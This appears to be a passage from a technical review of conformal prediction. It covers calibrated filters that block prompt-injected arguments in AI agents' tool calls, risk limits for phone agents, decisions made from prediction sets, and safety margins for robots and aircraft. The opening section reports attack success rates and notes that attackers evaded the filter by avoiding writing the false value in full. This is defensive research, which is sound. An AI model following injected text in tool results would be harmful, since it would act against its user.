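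Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, certify each argument by its role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A loss occurs when the filter allows an argument that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes. About 12% of the arguments in their data are targets, so a limit of 1% on all arguments would still allow violations in up to about 8% of targets. On one benchmark, a filter with an overall limit of 10% allowed violations in only 2.9% of arguments, but these included every target that an attacker had changed.

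Their solution is Mondrian calibration, with the roles as the groups. They tested it on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from two prompt-injection benchmarks. With a 1% limit for targets, the measured rate was between 0.0% and 0.3%. The score in that test was computed from the attacker's text, which a real filter wouldn't have. With a score usable in practice and a 2% limit, the rate was still at most 0.3%.

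The next table compares this method with some alternatives on the practical score. Task success depends on whether the filter rejects a suspicious call or replaces the doubtful value with a trusted one.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Task success, rejecting | Task success, replacing | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal limit on the average field | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
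| Fixed threshold for each argument, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Whether the option in the last row is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. Those drawbacks may also differ in live use, because the agent in a recorded run cannot try something else after the filter intervenes.

Credentials were too rare for a separate 1% limit, which requires 99 examples, because no split of the data had more than 22. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands, so the guarantee again applies only to the average across the group, not to credentials alone.

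The limit also depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of the targets were under attack. If attackers reach only 1% of targets in ordinary use, a filter that allows every attack would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a better version for this purpose, which calibrates only on fields under attack and limits the share of attacks that get through.

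With a weak score, meeting any such limit means interfering with a lot of harmless content. When attackers avoided writing the false value out in full, the method stayed within a 2% limit after recalibration, but only by changing or blocking 84% of harmless fields.

### Certifying taps on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model estimates how risky each proposed action, such as a tap, a swipe or some typing, is on the current screen, and the system carries out the action if the estimate is below a calibrated threshold. The loss for an action is 1 if it is harmful and the system carries it out. With a risk limit of 5%, the system carried out 89.95% of 1,075 held-out steps without interruption, and 2.42% of the 1,075 steps were both harmful and carried out.

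Feng and colleagues write that a limit of 1% means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees something weaker, because it divides the number of harmful actions by all proposed actions, including those the system stops. On a separate set of 150 dangerous tasks, harmful actions made up 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of the steps that went ahead. The guarantee didn't cover these tasks, because people had written them independently of the calibration data.

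AutoGLM, a phone agent without this protection, had a lower rate of harm per proposed step on the same tasks (3.58%) because it carried out fewer steps. Of the steps it carried out, 6.42% were harmful. The rate per proposed step is therefore a poor way to compare agents.

The threshold also does not control what happens to a rejected action. CORA passes it to a second model, which can abort it, ask the user, or tell the agent to reconsider. When Feng and colleagues replaced that model with simple rules, executed harm rose above 8%, although the limit was 5%. The guarantee presumably covered only the actions that passed the first check.

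### From single steps to long tasks

A limit for each step can sound much safer than it is. If 5% of proposed actions are harmful and go ahead, a task with 20 actions has one such action on average. The average for the task is the sum of the averages for its steps, however the harmful actions are spread across tasks.

The chance that a task contains at least one failure depends on how failures are spread across tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task that requires both of its steps to succeed, each of which succeeds half the time. If one coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds half the time. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a quarter, which is wrong in both cases.

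The table shows the chance of at least one failure when each step fails 1% of the time.

| Steps in the task | All failures fall in the same few tasks | Failures are independent | No task has more than one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

A user can't tell from a guarantee for each step which column applies. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked, so the middle column can't be assumed to apply. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

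Some failures matter less than the table suggests. An agent can repeat a failed search and still finish the task, but it can't take back a password it has sent to a stranger. When a failure would cause irreversible harm, the guarantee should limit the chance of it happening even once.

To keep that chance below 5% over 50 steps, whichever column applies, the limit for each step would have to be 0.1%, which requires at least 999 labelled steps. The steps would also have to be exchangeable, which is doubtful when they come from the same runs. It is usually better to calibrate on whole tasks and count a task as a loss if any of its steps does harm. This requires at least 19 tasks, or 950 steps if each task has 50, which is about as much labelling. Only the tasks then need to be exchangeable, and the steps within each task can depend on one another in any way. CROP does the same with chains of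 reasoning.

CROP cuts a chain of reasoning after it is complete, but blocking an agent's action changes what the agent does next. Recorded runs from an unfiltered agent therefore don't show how the filtered agent will behave. As with the bank's lending threshold, the developer needs new data from the filtered agent in use, and changing the threshold can change the agent's behaviour again.

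## Do prediction sets lead to better decisions?

A prediction set can contain the correct label and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the camera by the sheep returns "fox, wolf" at night, and the ranger has to decide whether to get up and check the flock. If she goes out, her loss is 1. If she stays in bed, her loss is 0 if the animal is a fox and 10 if it is a wolf. Going out gives her a lower average loss whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%.

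Her threshold doesn't account for these costs. At an error level of 0.1, her sets include every label with a probability of at least 28%, so the set for a picture with 75% for fox and 25% for wolf contains only "fox". If the model's probabilities are right, she should still go out. At an error level of 0.05, the threshold would be the largest of her 19 scores, 0.91, and the set for the same picture would contain both "fox" and "wolf". The coverage guarantee holds at both levels, so she can't use it to decide which is better for protecting her sheep.

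Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse this gap with decision theory in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A decision problem consists of the available actions, the possible truths and a payoff for each combination. A prediction is useful to the extent that it raises the payoff an ideal user can expect. A user with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each answer is right, can calculate the expected payoff of every action and choose the best. A prediction set doesn't give the probability of each answer it contains, and coverage can't supply these probabilities because it is an average over all cases.

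The user therefore needs some strategy for turning a set into a choice, and different strategies can lead to opposite choices. Given "fox, wolf", the ranger would go out if she treated the two animals as equally likely or if she assumed the worst. But if nobody has seen a wolf in the area for ten years, she might put the chance of a wolf at 1% and stay in.

Calibrated probabilities would be better than a set for this purpose, but the ranger may not have them. The realistic alternative to a set is often a model's own confidence scores, which can be badly wrong.

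### Recht's objection and Hullman's reply

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, questioned whether average guarantees help anyone make decisions. Jessica Hullman summarizes his objections and replies to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). Recht argues that people want coverage for the case in front of them, which no method can guarantee without assumptions. He also argues that acting on predictions often changes the data and breaks exchangeability, and he criticizes researchers for caring more about having a guarantee than about whether the intervals are narrow enough to use.

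Recht's most distinctive objection is about recourse, the chance to correct a bad decision later. If a doctor can change a treatment that isn't working, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". Making a single prediction and correcting course later would then work nearly as well as any other approach.

Hullman accepts most of the limitations but not this conclusion. She gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a skin condition with the help of a neural network. The doctor may know things about the patient that the network doesn't. A list of possible diagnoses could remind a hurried doctor of one they would have missed, but it could also distract them with diagnoses that don't apply. Hullman concludes that the value of a set depends on the decision, how the set was built and what the doctor would otherwise have seen. She adds that Recht overlooks methods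 with guarantees for particular groups or classes.

The statistician Andrew Gelman commented that recourse matters most in a series of small decisions. For one large, irreversible decision, a single prediction may leave out too much. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of three points, concluding that she will lose would be a serious mistake, because she has about a 37% chance of winning if the errors are normally distributed.

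Gelman's example is a good reply to Recht, but it supports using probabilities more than prediction sets. A 90% interval for the candidate's share of the vote would run from about 44% to 54%, which includes both winning and losing. Someone deciding whether to bet on her would still need to know that her probability of winning is 37%.

### What happened when people used the sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. The first task had 20 possible labels and the other two had 10 each.

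For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers chose the error level so that the conformal sets had about the same coverage as the three-label lists, and they told participants the coverage. They did not show the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-label lists. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

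However, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, so participants would have done better by always choosing it, had they known which label it was. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names. In the photograph task, people with sets were more accurate than the model, but so were people with no help. The trial had no group that saw only the top label, so it can't show whether a set is more useful than a single prediction.

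Much of the benefit came from sets with one label. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with less efficient sets, which averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same size, but the second version had fewer one-label sets. A one-label set gives the user the model's top answer when the model is most confident, which the other displays in the trial never did.

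Participants chose a label from the conformal set at about the rate of its stated coverage, for example 92% of the time in the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variation in set size may help people judge when to trust a set. But the similar averages don't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct label. For objects that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

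Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Hullman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got less favourable results with a harder task. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Four of each person's images were ordinary, and the other 12 had severe blur, snow or frost added to make them unlike the calibration images.

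| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, ordinary images | Zhang and colleagues, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 10 or 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other displays with predictions | Top three labels | Top label or top ten | Top label or top ten |
| Average labels in a set | 1.7 to 2.5 | 11 (easy), 30 (hard) | 17 (easy), 61 (hard) |
| Accuracy with sets, compared with those displays | Higher | Equal or lower | Slightly higher |

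The results conflict less than they seem to. In the first trial, conformal sets were shorter than the alternative and had about the same coverage. For the ordinary images that Zhang and colleagues showed people, the sets averaged about 20 labels, though many had fewer than ten. The top-ten list already contained the right label for 97.9% of all ordinary images. The other displays also gave probabilities, which may have helped people decide whether to trust the predictions.

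For distorted images, the advantage shifted to conformal sets. Among the 20 hardest, the top-ten list contained the right label for eight images and the conformal set for 18. People could apparently make some use of very long sets when the shorter list usually omitted the right label.

The sample also had more long sets than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers balanced it by difficulty and set size. In the pool of ordinary images, 56% had sets with at most one label. A one-label set looks almost the same as the top prediction, so a more typical sample would probably have shown a smaller difference.

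The coverage guarantee did not apply to the distorted images. In a follow-up post, Hullman reports that coverage stayed above 80% across the whole pool of them, and writes that she would have liked to test sets whose stated coverage was false as well. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from sets whose coverage stays fairly high under a shift, but not what they would do with sets whose coverage had fallen sharply, as it did in Lawal and colleagues' engineering comparison.

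A system can also forbid any answer outside the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this made people more accurate than letting them choose freely, provided the model was well calibrated. But users who must choose from the set can't be right more often than the set contains the correct answer. A doctor who can see that the correct diagnosis is missing couldn't enter it.

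### How medical papers misread the guarantee

Participants in these trials saw the coverage figure on screen, but doctors are more likely to learn about it from medical papers, some of which describe it wrongly. Jessica Hullman lists four common errors in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*.

For an individual patient, the most serious mistake is to read the 90% coverage of a conformal prediction set as a measure of the uncertainty in her own case, when it is an average over the whole population of patients. A commentary in *Nature Medicine*, for example, notes that every patient is unique and recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is understandable because the set does depend on the patient's own scan or record.

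The usual nonconformity score can't reliably detect distribution shift, because a model can be confident about a kind of patient it has never seen. Other papers suggest that it can when they describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is. The newer methods for handling shifts still require the user to specify which shifts they should withstand, so it is also a mistake to present them as free of assumptions.

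Hullman attributes the fourth error to sceptics, who reject conformal prediction as a whole because its simplest version guarantees only marginal coverage. She points out that they ignore the versions that give guarantees for groups or classes.

A reader of Hullman's 2024 post raised a fifth problem. When prediction sets have 90% coverage, someone who sees a set with one label may assume that such sets are right at least 90% of the time. Suppose 60% of a clinic's sets contain one diagnosis, which is right 85% of the time, and the other 40% contain several, which include the right one 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5% = 90%. But a doctor who treats patients with one-label sets immediately and sends the rest for more tests will treat 15% of the first group for the wrong condition.

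Coverage doesn't always fall below the target for sets with at most one label. In Zhang and colleagues' pool of ordinary images, such sets had 96.1% coverage, slightly above the 95% target. The clinic still has to check, because the marginal guarantee allows coverage for these sets to be above or below the target.

### Guarding against the worst answer in the set

The case for prediction sets is stronger when the user wants to avoid bad outcomes rather than maximize the average payoff. Such a user can apply the max-min rule, which chooses the action whose worst payoff across the answers in the set is highest. If the set contains the true answer, the actual payoff will be at least that high.

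With the set "fox, wolf", staying in bed could cost the ranger 10 and going out costs 1, so she goes out and the promise is a loss of at most 1. With "fox" alone she stays in bed, and the promise is no loss at all. Whenever the set contains the truth, the result is at least as good as promised. Therefore

P(actual payoff ≥ promised payoff) ≥ P(the set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α

Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a user who wants the best promises on average, subject to this limit on broken ones, can work from prediction sets without making that average worse. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, restate the result and build on it. The result holds because any decision rule whose promises hold at least 90% of the time can be replaced by one that uses prediction sets. For each case, the set contains every answer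 for which the original rule's chosen action would turn out at least as well as promised. These sets have at least 90% coverage, and applying the max-min rule to them gives promises at least as good as the original ones.

The sets in this argument depend on the payoffs. A farmer who would lose a prize ram and a tourist who only wants a photograph would generally need different sets from the same camera. The ranger's usual sets still give her valid guarantees, but probably not the best available.

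The rule also doesn't limit the loss when the true label is outside the set. In the picture with 75% for fox and 25% for wolf, the set is "fox", so the ranger following the max-min rule stays in bed. If the probabilities are right, the promise of no loss fails for one such picture in four, with a loss of 10 each time. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) adds a penalty for possible losses outside the set. Its method, ROCP, builds sets to minimize the combined risk while keeping marginal coverage. In tests that included medical diagnosis, ROCP led to fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives, particularly when errors outside the set caused large losses.

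In a simple version of this idea, the ranger could assume a 10% chance that the truth is outside the set. If missing a wolf meant a loss of 20, staying in bed could then mean an average loss of 2 (0.1 × 20), so she would go out even when the set was "fox". But she would do the same for every picture whose set left out "wolf", even a very clear picture of a fox, because the 10% is an average over all pictures.

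### When the average hides a dangerous treatment

The max-min rule's guarantee is an average over all decisions, so a risky action can fail often if safer actions fail rarely enough to offset it. Zhu and colleagues give surgery as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a clinic's system recommends surgery or monitoring for 1,000 patients with a lump, with a guarantee that the recommendation will suit the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

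| Recommended treatment | Patients | Treatment suits the diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Monitoring | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The system meets its coverage guarantee overall, but 40 of the 100 people it recommends for surgery don't need it. This can arise naturally when the system recommends surgery only if the prediction set excludes "harmless", because the patients it selects will include those whose sets wrongly exclude that diagnosis.

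Zhu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. Ordinary calibration by group can't provide this, because the groups depend on the thresholds. If the clinic raises the threshold used for surgery, more sets will include "harmless" and some patients will move to monitoring. Both groups then contain different people, so the coverage in each has to be recalculated.

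Their method, AC-RAC, gives each action its own threshold and adjusts the thresholds together. It uses the same kind of penalty as Gibbs and colleagues' method for overlapping groups. For independent data without tied scores, it has the same coverage bounds, with actions in place of groups.

With two treatments and 1,000 calibration patients, coverage among surgical patients would be between 90% and 92% if 10% of cases had surgery. If only 1% had surgery, the upper bound would exceed 100%, so the method might be much more cautious than necessary. These figures are averages over calibration sets, so a clinic with few labelled cases could have lower coverage.

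The stronger guarantee also has the drawback that the best decision rule may no longer be one based on prediction sets, although Zhu and colleagues prove that suitable sets always lead to a valid rule. Suppose a specialized treatment works very well for a few easy cases and badly for everyone else. A rule that doesn't rely on sets could reserve the treatment for those cases. A rule based on sets must also account for patients near the boundary, and may give some of the easy cases the default treatment to maintain its guarantee. Prediction sets therefore contain all the information needed for the best decision when a user wants safety on average, but not always when the user wants safety for every action.

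One experiment tested AC-RAC on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, using a table of payoffs for each combination and an error level of 5%. AC-RAC was the only method that met this limit for every action, and it made substantially fewer critical errors. Its average worst-case payoff was slightly lower than that of the earlier method by Kiyani and colleagues. AC-RAC recommended quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the other methods never recommended it.

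Zhu and colleagues point out that their sets were only slightly larger than the earlier method's, averaging 3.37 diagnoses instead of 3.25. But there were only four possible diagnoses, so neither method narrowed them down much. The sets can still support a choice of treatment, because they are meant to include every diagnosis for which the chosen action would provide at least the promised benefit, but a doctor who wanted to identify the patient's illness would need a different set.

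The theory also assumes that the user's decision doesn't change the truth being predicted. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since quarantine doesn't change what an X-ray showed, but not for a prediction of how long a patient will live, which may depend on whether she has the operation. Records of surgical patients include how they fared after surgery, but not how they would have fared without it. To certify its choice by survival, a clinic would need a prediction set for the outcome under the treatment it actually chooses, as well as assumptions or a randomized trial to make the treated patients comparable with the rest.

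## What does it certify about vehicles, robots and aircraft?

Unlike a doctor reading an X-ray, a car can change what it is trying to predict, because its speed can affect where a pedestrian walks. Vehicles and robots also need predictions that hold for a whole manoeuvre, since a single wrong one can cause a collision. Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to both problems, though mostly in simulation.

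### How a margin of error enters a controller

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, designed a controller for a robot that moves among pedestrians.

1. Record how people walk, and train a neural network on some of the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's path.
2. On the other recordings, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Conformal calibration turns these errors into a margin.
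3. Plan a route that stays at least the required distance plus the margin away from every predicted position.
4. Carry out the first step of the plan, see where everyone is now, and plan again.

Suppose the robot must stay 1 metre from people and the margin is 0.6 metres. It plans to stay 1.6 metres from each person's predicted position. If the person is within 0.6 metres of that position, the robot is at least 1 metre away. The robot therefore keeps its distance at least as often as the prediction regions contain the people.

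This works only if a permitted route exists at every step. In a crowd, large margins can cover the whole pavement and leave the robot stuck. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates predictions in a similar way, points out that the guarantee covers only the objects and times in the calibration. At eight predictions a second, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 19 centimetres between predictions.

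Lindemann and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car kept its distance in 99 of 100 runs, but the 95% guarantee didn't strictly apply. To keep the planning problem solvable, they used smaller margins than the theorem requires and allowed the planner to relax the safety constraint. They also calibrated for 30 time steps, although each run had 60.

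### Why a whole path counts as one example

A person's position depends on where they were a moment earlier, so the errors along a path aren't exchangeable. If the network predicts a turn incorrectly, its predictions for the next two seconds will probably also be wrong. Recordings of 50 pedestrians at 20 moments each therefore provide 50 calibration examples, not 1,000.

Lindemann and colleagues calibrated each time step separately and divided the error level among the steps, which has the same drawback as certifying an agent's actions one by one. With a 5% limit for a 20-step path, the region for each step can miss only 0.25% of the time, so a finite margin requires at least 399 recorded paths, compared with 19 if the limit were not divided. The margins are also wider than necessary when several misses fall on the same path. In a test with simulated pedestrians, the regions contained 498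 of 500 whole paths (99.6%).

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, instead give the whole path one score:

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T)

Here Rₜ is the prediction error at step t and wₜ is a weight. If the calibrated threshold is C, the margin at step t is C/wₜ. Whenever R is at most C, every error is within its margin, so the guarantee covers the whole path without dividing the error level among the steps.

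Errors grow with time, so without the weights the margin for the next eighth of a second would be as wide as the one for two and a half seconds ahead. With weights of 10 and 1 for those two steps and a threshold of 1.5 metres, the margins are 15 centimetres and 1.5 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on a separate set of paths, so that the formula for the score is fixed before calibration begins.

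They compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet avoiding the ground, with a target of 95%.

| | One score for the whole path | Error level divided among the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps: fewest calibration paths | 19 | 399 |
| Pedestrians: share of whole paths covered | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Fighter jet, 25 steps: fewest calibration paths | 19 | 499 |
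| Fighter jet: share of whole paths covered | 95.3% | 99.3% |

The single score also gave smaller regions, especially for the pedestrians, whose prediction errors included more extreme values. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both kinds of guarantee for estimates of a moving system's state.

Some controllers still use a weaker guarantee. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which steers a robot that balances on a ball, guarantees coverage only at each step separately. With a 5% error level and 20 steps, this guarantee could hold even if every path contained a miss.

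Searching through many plans can also weaken the guarantee, since some dangerous ones will pass the check by luck. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) states that its guarantee doesn't hold simultaneously for all the candidates its planner examines. The guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if the selection preserves exchangeability, and picking the plan that looks best can easily violate that condition.

### When the plan changes how people move

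All of this assumes the robot doesn't affect the people around it. Lindemann and colleagues say this is roughly true of a car that drives cautiously, but a smaller margin lets the car drive closer to people, who may then behave differently.

Recordings of how people move determine the safety margin, which determines the plan. But the plan affects how people move, so the old recordings no longer describe them. New recordings give a new margin, which changes the plan again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

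Their solution starts with a margin so large that the first plan is safe. The robot carries out that plan many times and records how others react. Calibration on those recordings gives q, the margin that the current plan needs. The next margin then includes an allowance for how much reactions could change under the next plan:

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

κ limits how far a change in the margin can shift other people's paths. When the margin is shrinking, the smallest new margin that satisfies this condition is (q + κ × old margin)/(1 + κ). In the drone experiment, the margin started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the margin was about 1 metre.

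Each update comes with a guarantee that the next plan will be safe at the chosen rate, with a stated confidence. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check with real people. One is that a small change in the car's motion causes only a proportionately small change in a pedestrian's path. Someone deciding whether to cross can violate this, because a slightly slower car may make them step into the road.

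The user also has to know κ, and a safe theoretical value can be very large. If a small difference in a pedestrian's position can grow by 10% at every step, one factor in the formula for κ is about 1,160 after 50 steps, compared with 50 if the difference doesn't grow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

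They tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs before each update and a coverage target of 90%. The margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, while coverage stayed at the target. With a fixed margin of about 0.54, calibrated once, the prediction region almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the allowance also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, though coverage later recovered. These misses didn't necessarily cause collisions, because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car and could leave the region in a safe direction.

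The drone test is weaker evidence. One drone flew among five others in simulation, and it had no collisions under any of the four methods compared, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The new method let the drone make more progress towards its goal, but the method's margin wasn't guaranteed to converge, because the proof requires κ to be below 1/3.

Another problem is that the drone calibration does not guarantee 90% coverage for all the drones together. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculated a margin for each of the five other drones, used the largest, and wrote that safety then holds for all of them at once. But a 90% guarantee for each drone allows the margin to fail for at least one of them in up to half of all flights. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but to guarantee this they would need to score each flight by its largest error across all the drones,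 as Cleaveland and colleagues do across time steps.

A robot can also keep adjusting the margin as it moves. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this with elliptical regions, which fit people's movements better than circles when errors are larger in one direction. This method needs no model of how people react, but it usually guarantees only the long-run average miss rate, so misses can still cluster in one crowded minute.

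### Warning a test pilot

A warning system avoids much of the circularity because it doesn't change the flight until it sounds an alarm. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents one for pilots flying aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown.

In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the system had to warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that. The system predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, compares it with states from earlier safe and unsafe flights, and sounds an alarm if it is close enough to the unsafe ones.

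Calibration used 50 unsafe flights, each with different handling characteristics. As in Luo and colleagues' driver-alert system, the guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten such datasets and tested the results on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, and few safe flights triggered an alarm. A simpler score, based directly on predicted sideways acceleration, separated safe from unsafe flights even better. Their general method is therefore more useful when nobody can write the safety limit as a formula.

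All the flights were simulated with a linear model of the aircraft, and the guarantee holds for a real flight only if the real aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated ones. That is doubtful near an aircraft's limits, where test pilots need the warning. A quarter of a second is also about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a pilot may not have time to stop the manoeuvre.

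Feldman and colleagues also propose showing the pilot a continuously updated risk figure. A pilot who eases off when the figure rises would no longer be flying the manoeuvre used in calibration, so this display could reintroduce the circularity.

Monitors calibrated only on normal operation can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but not on missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates its monitor on successful runs of a two-armed robot. It warns that even the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly hold in deployment, where hardware wears out and sensors drift.

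### Taking control from an unsafe driver

A safety filter lets an ordinary controller drive until it is about to do something dangerous, then hands control to a more cautious one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested this on a simulated car overtaking another on a highway with oncoming traffic.

A neural network estimates how far from a crash the car would stay if the cautious controller took over. Conformal calibration on 10,000 simulated states measures how much the network overestimates this distance, and the filter subtracts that amount before deciding whether to switch to the cautious controller. Tabbara and colleagues trained five such filters from different random starting points and combined them. When all five judged the ordinary controller unsafe, the combined system followed the filter with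 the highest corrected estimate.

| Controller | Runs with a crash or departure from the road, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 23 |
| Worst single filter | 11 |
| Average single filter | 4.2 |
| Best single filter | 1 |
| Combination of all five | 2 |

The combination is useful because a developer may not know in advance which filter will be best. Tabbara and colleagues write that it matched the best single filter. The combination failed twice and the best single filter failed once, but 50 runs are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

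The calibration didn't make the filters reliably safe, because subtracting a larger amount makes the filter switch to the cautious controller earlier, in situations that were rare in that controller's training. In the experiment, requiring more caution didn't consistently reduce failures. The worst filter also had the largest correction, and Tabbara and colleagues blame the excessive caution this caused. But a large correction also means the network's estimates were poor to begin with, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

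For this reason, they certify the finished system separately by running it from new starting positions and counting failures. If two of 50 new runs failed, the failure rate would be below about 12% with 95% confidence. In their conformal proof, they choose the error level after counting the failures, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the limit is still valid because it equals the Clopper–Pearson limit.

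### Finding the runway

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used some real images in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. In the landing system they consider, a neural network draws a box around the runway in a camera image. Later stages locate the runway's corners inside the box and use them to calculate the aircraft's position, so a box that cuts off a corner can make the calculated position wrong.

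Researchers trained two runway detectors on 11,546 synthetic images. They ran the conformal experiments on part of a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images. Both detectors were nearly perfect by the usual measure of overlap, but their boxes rarely contained the whole runway. Conformal calibration moved each side of the boxes outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the detector and the type of margin. With a target of 70%, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway.

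Coverage probably exceeded the target because Zouzou and colleagues divided the error level among the four sides of the box. Scoring each box by its largest error on any side would avoid this, as a single score does for paths.

A target of 70% is far too low for landing an aircraft, but the method allows higher ones. With 299 independent examples and the largest score as the threshold, a developer could be 95% confident that at most 1% of boxes would cut off part of the runway. The boxes would be larger, and if they are too large, the corners are harder to locate precisely. If many images come from the same landing, each landing should count as one example.

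The guarantee also applies only to boxes that the researchers could match to a runway, so it doesn't limit how often the detector misses the runway altogether. The test pools real and synthetic images, so coverage could be lower on the real ones.

### What an aviation regulator asks for

Zouzou and colleagues say that conformal prediction can help satisfy regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been studying the approval of neural networks. In projects from 2020 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, examined whether developers can guarantee a network's performance, among other questions. EASA's later MLEAP project, which ended in 2024, looked at how to assess training data, generalization and robustness.

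EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out the evidence the agency expects for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The table compares some of its main demands with what a conformal result can provide.

| Demand | What a conformal result can contribute | What still needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A defined operating domain, such as the permitted runways, weather and light | Nothing | Whether the description includes every condition that matters |
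| Data that represent this domain | Nothing, because the guarantee assumes it | How the developer collected and checked the data |
| A bound on how performance generalizes to new cases | A limit on the miss rate, with a stated confidence | Accuracy of the network itself, and performance in rare conditions |
| Monitoring in use | A calibrated warning, or an alarm when the miss rate rises | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, and true answers that arrive in time |
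| Robustness to small changes in the input | Little, unless the method is designed for such changes | Tests or proofs for the changes that could occur |
| Human factors, security and ethics | Nothing | Separate assessments |

The generalization bound is the closest match, but it has to hold for the particular system in use, not just on average over calibration sets. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that the usual bound for a calibrated safety filter holds only on average. The developer also has to report the size of the prediction regions, since a very poor detector can reach 99% coverage by drawing a box around most of the image.

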